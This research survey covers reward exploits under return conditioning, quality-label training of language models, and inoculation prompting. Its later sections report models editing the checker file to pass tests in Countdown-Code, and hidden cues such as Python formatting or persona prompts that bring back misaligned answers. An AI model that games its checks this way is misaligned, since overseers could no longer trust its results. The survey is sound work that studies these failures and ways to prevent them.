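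The return computed from the written reward rises every round, so it can't be used to detect the exploit. Russo's guarantee that exact success conditioning never makes a policy worse is about success as the labels define it, so it still holds when the labels count the exploit as success.

Marks suggested always drawing a fixed share of the training data, such as half, from the original human demonstrations. With the same top-5% rule, the exploit's share would then be 0.2%, 2.1% and 21% after the first three rounds, and 100% after the fourth. The human data would slow the exploit's spread, but the rule would still select the exploit whenever it scored higher than the demonstrations.

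The exploit takes longer to spread under a less selective rule. If the policy imitates the top half of episodes, the exploit's share only doubles each round, so it takes 14 rounds to reach 100%. The policy's legitimate improvement would usually be slower too.

In practice, the exploit might spread more slowly if it is hard to repeat, or faster if the network finds new versions of it. The Online Decision Transformer also mixes old and new episodes and conditions on twice an expert's return, so these figures do not predict its behaviour.

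### Asking for a moderate return

A fixed target can stop this spread. In Gwern's example, an owner who asks for exactly 125 selects ordinary episodes with that return. The exploit scores 10,000, so it doesn't match the request in any later round. Asking for "at least 125" would include the exploit. Asking for 7 instead of 9 protects the courier's owner in the same way.

This works only if the exploit has a different return from acceptable behaviour. If the door sensor gives the same reading for broken and intact parcels, a policy conditioned on a return of 7 breaks parcels about as often as they were broken on the recorded courtyard trips. The owner also has to know a return that the policy can achieve without the exploit, and use it as the target.

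Gwern's example of an agent that controls its own score shows another limit. Suppose ordinary play scores exactly 125 by chance in 10% of episodes, while an exploit used in one episode in 10,000 scores 125 every time. Conditioning on 125 multiplies the exploit's odds by 10. If the policy is repeatedly retrained on its own new episodes and conditioned on 125 again, the exploit's share rises to 0.1%, 1%, 9%, 50% and then 91%.

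The agent can do all of this without planning, because conditioning favours actions that make the requested return more likely. In a random environment, it therefore also favours exploits that remove the randomness. If ordinary play were deterministic, imitating the episodes that scored 125 would always score 125, and the exploit's share would stop at 0.1%.

### The missing comparison

There seems to be no published experiment that trains a return-conditioned policy and a reward maximiser on the same exploitable reward. Li and colleagues gave both kinds of method the same wrong rewards, but these were zeros and random numbers, which do not create a specific exploit for the learner to discover.

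The closest experiment is Carey's, which compared reward maximisers with policies that imitated the top-scoring human demonstrations, on tasks whose written rewards were faulty. A driving task rewarded being far to the right, so the maximiser stayed on a hill instead of going to the finish. A hopping task rewarded leaning forward, and the maximiser leaned until it fell over. In a pinball game, the maximiser scored points in a way the designer didn't want, by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

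The imitators had a higher true score than the maximiser in all three tasks. But imitating only the demonstrations that the faulty reward ranked highest clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, when the policy copied the top 1%. It did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. The protection against the faulty reward therefore came mainly from imitating people rather than from how the policy used the reward. The maximisers learned by exploring, while the imitators had human demonstrations, so the experiment does not show how much of the difference came from the method and how much from the data.

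A direct test would train both methods on the same recorded trips, with networks of similar size, and vary how many trips contain a known exploit. It would condition the return-conditioned policy on a typical return, a high percentile and the maximum, and train the reward maximisers with several strengths of pessimism or KL penalty. For each policy, it would measure the written return, the true return and how often the policy used the exploit. Training every method on a corrected reward as well would help distinguish a policy that avoids the exploit from one that ignores rewards altogether.

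The same experiment could then continue online, with equal numbers of new trips for each method. Marks suggested suitable tasks, including the tomato-watering grid world and the Atari game Qbert, which has a bug that gives unlimited points. Recording the exploit's share of trips after every round would show whether it spreads gradually, as Marks expected, or takes over suddenly, as Gwern expected.

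## Quality labels in language model training

Developers can apply return conditioning to text by using a quality label in place of a return. They score each piece of text, put either the score or a "good" or "bad" token in front of it, and train a language model on all of it. To use the model, they start the context with "good". The labels can be wrong, just as rewards can. A problem specific to text is that anyone can send a language model a prompt without a label.

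### Labels throughout pretraining

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained small language models from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. They used a classifier to score every sentence for toxicity, such as insults and threats, and put a "good" or "bad" token in front of the sentence according to its score. Training was otherwise ordinary next-token prediction. A second experiment used the labels to mark personal information, such as email addresses, and a third used them to mark Python code that broke a style guide.

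When asked for good text, the model trained with labels had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without them. Discarding low-scoring documents also reduced bad text, but on the personal information and code tasks it moved the model's predictions much further from those of GPT-3, which the researchers took as a sign of lost ability. A model trained on labelled text can learn from bad sentences without imitating them later.

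Labels also worked better when used from the start of training. On personal information, where a lower score is better, the model scored 0.0013 with labels throughout training and 0.0018 with labels only in the second half. An automated attacker searched for prompts that drew out personal information. It needed ten rounds to get as bad a score from a model trained with labels throughout as it got in one round from a model fine-tuned later, but the scores were still getting worse after ten rounds.

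Errors in the labels limit the quality of the text a model generates for the label "good". Suppose 10% of sentences are rude, and the classifier labels 90% of the rude sentences and 5% of the polite ones "bad". Of the sentences labelled "good", 1.2% are rude, so a model that imitates them perfectly is rude 1.2% of the time. More data labelled by the same classifier would not lower this rate. If the classifier always misses sarcasm, the model learns to associate sarcastic insults with the label "good".

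Every sentence in these experiments had a label, so a prompt without one was unfamiliar to the model. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), suggests that this explains part of the apparent loss of ability, because the GPT-3 text used to measure that loss had no labels. The model had also learned to predict the labels, so it could write "bad" before its next sentence and then write a sentence to match. In the experiments on toxicity and personal information, the researchers prevented this by setting the probability of both label tokens to zero.

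A developer can prepare the model for missing labels by hiding them from some training examples, as RECAP does for robots. But the model then learns to match the overall mix of good and bad examples when it has no label. In the example above, it would be rude 10% of the time.

### Quark

Korbak and colleagues labelled a fixed collection of text. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, had the model write new text and learn from it:

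1. GPT-2, an early language model, continues a set of prompts, and an online service scores each continuation for toxicity.
2. A program sorts the continuations into five equal groups by score and gives each group its own token.
3. The model trains on all five groups, with each group's token in the context and a KL penalty for moving away from the original GPT-2.
4. The model writes new continuations with the best group's token in the context. These join the pool, and the program sorts it again.

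The groups are relative, so the standard for the best token rises as the pool improves, like the percentile targets that Marks proposed. Lu and colleagues compared Quark with PPO. They had each model write 25 continuations of each prompt and counted how often at least one was toxic:

| Model | Prompts like those in training | Story-writing prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52.0% | 61.0% |
| PPO | 4.4% | 4.8% |
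| Quark | 3.5% | 1.8% |

The same service provided the training reward and the scores reported here, so a model could score well by exploiting the service's mistakes. Human raters found a smaller difference. On prompts like those in training, they judged Quark's text less toxic than PPO's in 12% of comparisons and more toxic in 12%. On the story prompts, they judged it less toxic in 15% and more toxic in 8%.

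Quark needed both the tokens and the fresh text. When new continuations came from the original GPT-2 instead of the improved model, the rate in the validation tests rose from 3.5% to 18.3%. It rose to 14.6% when the researchers removed the tokens and trained only on the best group. Keeping the token while training only on the best group lowered the rate to 1.4% but made the text much less fluent and varied.

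Lu and colleagues point out that a developer could delete the tokens for the most toxic groups before releasing a model, so that nobody could use them to request toxic text. Someone could still get toxic text with an ordinary prompt.

### Why reward maximisation became the main method

Labels did better in these early comparisons. Korbak and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty for fine-tuning, but left it out of the paper because its results were not competitive with those of supervised fine-tuning.

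Reward maximisation probably became the main method because developers turned to mathematics and programming, where, as *Countdown-Code* notes, success is often objectively measurable. A checker can score as many new attempts as the model can write, and Quark's results show how much new attempts matter. A policy gradient method can use those scores directly, and the finished model doesn't need a quality label in its prompt.

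This explanation is an inference, because the early studies did not test reasoning. They also used models with fewer than a billion parameters, so the results may not hold for today's much larger models.

### Reward tokens inside GRPO

Researchers have since returned to labels as an aid to reward maximisation. GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all the attempts at it get the same score. This often happens after a model has trained on expert demonstrations, because its attempts become nearly identical. *RC-GRPO* (Zhong, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses reward tokens to make the attempts differ.

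The tasks require a model to call a series of software tools, for example to find a file and move it. The model first trains on equal numbers of successful and failed attempts, each with a "high reward" or "low reward" token in the prompt. During GRPO, each of the five attempts at a task gets one of the two tokens at random. In testing, the prompt always has the "high reward" token.

Suppose the model succeeds 90% of the time with "high" and 10% of the time with "low". If all five attempts use "high", they get identical scores 59% of the time. If each attempt gets a random token, this happens only 6% of the time. Zhong and colleagues prove that the average variance within a group of G attempts is at least

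(G − 1)/G × p(1 − p) × ε²,

where p is the chance of choosing "high" and ε is the least difference in average reward between the two tokens. For this example, the bound is 0.128.

The bound shows that the advantages rarely vanish, but not that they help the model improve. Suppose every "high" attempt succeeds and every "low" one fails. Every "high" attempt then has a positive advantage, but the resulting changes cancel out on average, because the probabilities of the possible actions must add up to 1 and so can't all rise. The model can improve only from differences in results between attempts with the same token, or by learning something under "low" that also helps under "high".

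The test used 80 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark for tool use:

| First stage | Second stage | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 11.25% | 0% |
| Expert attempts | GRPO | 48.75% | 35.00% |
| Expert attempts | GRPO with tokens | 46.25% | 35.00% |
| Labelled successes and failures | GRPO | 73.75% | 46.25% |
| Labelled successes and failures | GRPO with tokens | 85.00% | 48.75% |

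Claude Opus 4.5 scored 61.25%, the highest of the five commercial models compared. But the smaller models had trained on 720 other tasks from the same benchmark, so the comparison does not show that they are better at using tools in general.

Most of Qwen's gain came from the first stage. Adding tokens to GRPO then helped Qwen solve nine more of the 80 tasks and Llama two more. With labels, the first stage made five passes over the data, compared with two without them. The listed batch size was 256 for GRPO with tokens and 64 for ordinary GRPO. Some of the improvement may come from these differences in settings.

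The method still depends on its checker. An attempt counts as a success only if it leaves the files or databases in the right state and makes every tool call that the reference solution marks as essential. A model that reaches the right result by a different route can therefore get the "low" label and no reward. The model also trains with a label token in every prompt, so omitting the token at test time would give the model an unfamiliar kind of prompt, as in Korbak and colleagues' experiments.

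### Labels that describe the evaluator

A label can instead describe how someone judged an answer. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, August 2026) proposes training a model on imperfect feedback while telling it what kind of evaluator gave that feedback. When the model is in use, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in the training data. The hope is that the model has learned how answers depend on the evaluator and can extend that pattern to the better one.

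In the first of two small experiments, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on political answers with a progressive or conservative slant. Each prompt named the slant of its answer, and at test time they replaced this label with "UNBIASED". Another language model judged 64.8% of the new answers even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels and 49.4% after training with shuffled labels, so the improvement depended on correct labels.

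However, Llama scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels prevented just under half of the damage from the slanted data, although the original model also refused to answer more often. The judge belonged to the same model family as the model that wrote the training answers, so it may have favoured their style.

In the second experiment, a user proposed an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and Qwen2.5-7B had to accept it as correct or reject it. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and accepting it earned s points, where s measured the evaluator's suggestibility. During training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the model received a label giving the evaluator's suggestibility. At test time, the label was 0%.

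The model wrongly accepted answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% after training without labels. But the result varied greatly between runs. Six of the nine learned to follow the label, while the other three still tended to agree with the user, as the original model did.

This was also a fairly easy test of the idea. Whenever s was below 1, honesty earned more than agreement, so the training data included evaluators who rewarded the right behaviour. A developer whose evaluators all share a mistake, or who doesn't know what the mistake is, cannot provide such examples. The developer also has to describe the better evaluator in every prompt, because the model isn't trained to assume one.

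### Permission during training

Inoculation prompting uses a label during training that developers deliberately remove when the model is in use. The training prompt asks for or permits an unwanted behaviour, such as cheating on a test. The model is meant to connect the behaviour with this request or permission and behave normally without it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic used the method in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview.

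Researchers tested models in *Countdown-Code*, where a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its answer in one file but can also edit the file that checks the answer. They first trained the models on 15,599 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, which had cheated in 1.2% of them, and then trained them further with GRPO. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, ended up cheating in over 96% of its attempts.

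They then repeated the GRPO stage with a prompt that described the loophole. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated in nearly 100% of attempts during training. When the researchers removed the description at test time, both models almost completely stopped cheating.

The drawback is that a model gets little practice at solving training problems if it cheats on nearly all of them. Qwen2.5-7B's true success rate fell early in training and only partly recovered. When the cheating examples were removed before the first stage, cheating stayed near zero and the true success rate reached about 78%, the highest of any method tested. A penalty for detected cheating also let the true success rate keep improving.

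Each remedy depends on different information. To filter the examples, someone has to check every answer once. To apply the penalty, a program has to detect edits to the wrong files during training. For inoculation, nobody has to label individual attempts, but the developer has to know about the loophole to describe it.

Recontextualisation changes the prompt between sampling and training. As Africa and Holmes describe it, the model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on them under a prompt that permits it. The discouraging prompt should produce fewer bad attempts. If a bad attempt still earns a high reward, the model learns it as something to do when the prompt permits it.

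In a forum post, Kohonen argues that frontier developers should prefer recontextualisation when training with verifiable rewards. On this view, inoculation mainly stops bad behaviour from spreading to new situations, rather than stopping reward hacking itself. The *Countdown-Code* results fit this view, since the inoculated models cheated constantly during training and stopped only when the prompt changed.

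### Partial protection

Other researchers have found weaker effects. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tested an inoculated model on coding tasks under four prompts and found average hacking rates from 23% to 45%. Without inoculation, the rate was 50% under a prompt that matched the one used in training. *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) also found only modest protection, with some loss of performance and large differences between runs.

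The wording of the prompt matters too. According to Anthropic, prompts that bring out a behaviour more strongly tend to inoculate against it better, but the correlation is noisy, so a good prompt can be hard to choose in advance. For more complex behaviour, *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* describes a case where the only prompt that worked relied heavily on the prompt used to generate the bad data. A developer with only a rough idea of what is wrong with the data may not be able to write such a prompt.

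### Cues that bring the behaviour back

Even when an inoculated model behaves well without the permission, other prompts can also make it misbehave. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to answer certain questions as Hitler would, with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They then asked for its name, using an answer format from the Hitler examples. Without a system prompt, seven of ten inoculated models claimed to be Hitler at most 1% of the time, compared with an average of 31% without inoculation. With the inoculation prompt, the successfully inoculated models did so nearly every time. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the behaviour back at a substantial rate, even though it means the opposite.

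A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and only very similar wording brought the behaviour back. The source of the training answers also matters. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions. The exact inoculation prompt then produced misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time when the wrong trivia answers came from GPT-4.1 itself, compared with 21.6% when the wrong trivia answers came from another model. Harmless or opposite versions of the prompt had no effect on the model trained on its own answers. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own answers, so the risk there may be lower, but training on its own answers did not help one of the other models tested.

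Training data can also contain labels that nobody intended. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples, then asked questions with and without a cue from the bad examples:

| Bad examples in GPT-4o's training | Cue in the question | Misaligned answers without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous fish recipes, 20% of data | A fishing trip instead of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
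| Insecure code, 90% of data | Answer in the form of a Python string | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |

In these models, the fishing trip and the Python format act like a "bad" token. A developer who tests only ordinary questions would conclude that both models are safe.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the model's internal activity under different prompts. The unwanted behaviour returned more strongly under prompts that produced activity closer to that under the inoculation prompt. Similarity in activity predicted this better than similarity in text alone, so a developer can't reliably find the dangerous prompts by searching for similar wording.

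### Labels that users cannot type

Any user can type a label written in ordinary English, so one response is to use a special token instead. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a "quarantine" token to mark contexts in which bad behaviour was allowed. English synonyms for the token still often increased misalignment, as did negated versions of the inoculation prompt.

Africa and Holmes first train a new token to represent the unwanted behaviour while keeping the rest of the model fixed. They then use this token as the inoculation prompt and delete it before release. In one test, they trained Qwen3.6-27B on reckless advice about extreme sports. When they trained it with an English inoculation prompt, typing that prompt into the finished model made 32% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. The same English prompt made only 0.1% of answers misaligned when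 they had trained the model with the token instead.

The behaviour is still in the model and returns when the token is put back. Another method, GRAFT, directs what the model learns from bad examples into separate parameters and then deletes those parameters, but this can also remove useful learning. The sports advice included historical background that the researchers wanted to keep. Gemma, another model they tested, gave such background in 13% of answers after GRAFT and 89% after training with the new token.

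Hiding the label doesn't help when the behaviour appears without one. Africa and Holmes also trained Qwen on data in which the assistant agreed with users' wrong answers to maths problems. Without inoculation, the model agreed with wrong answers 29.8% of the time. English inoculation with some clean examples lowered this to 17.7%, but the deleted token lowered it only to 27.4%.
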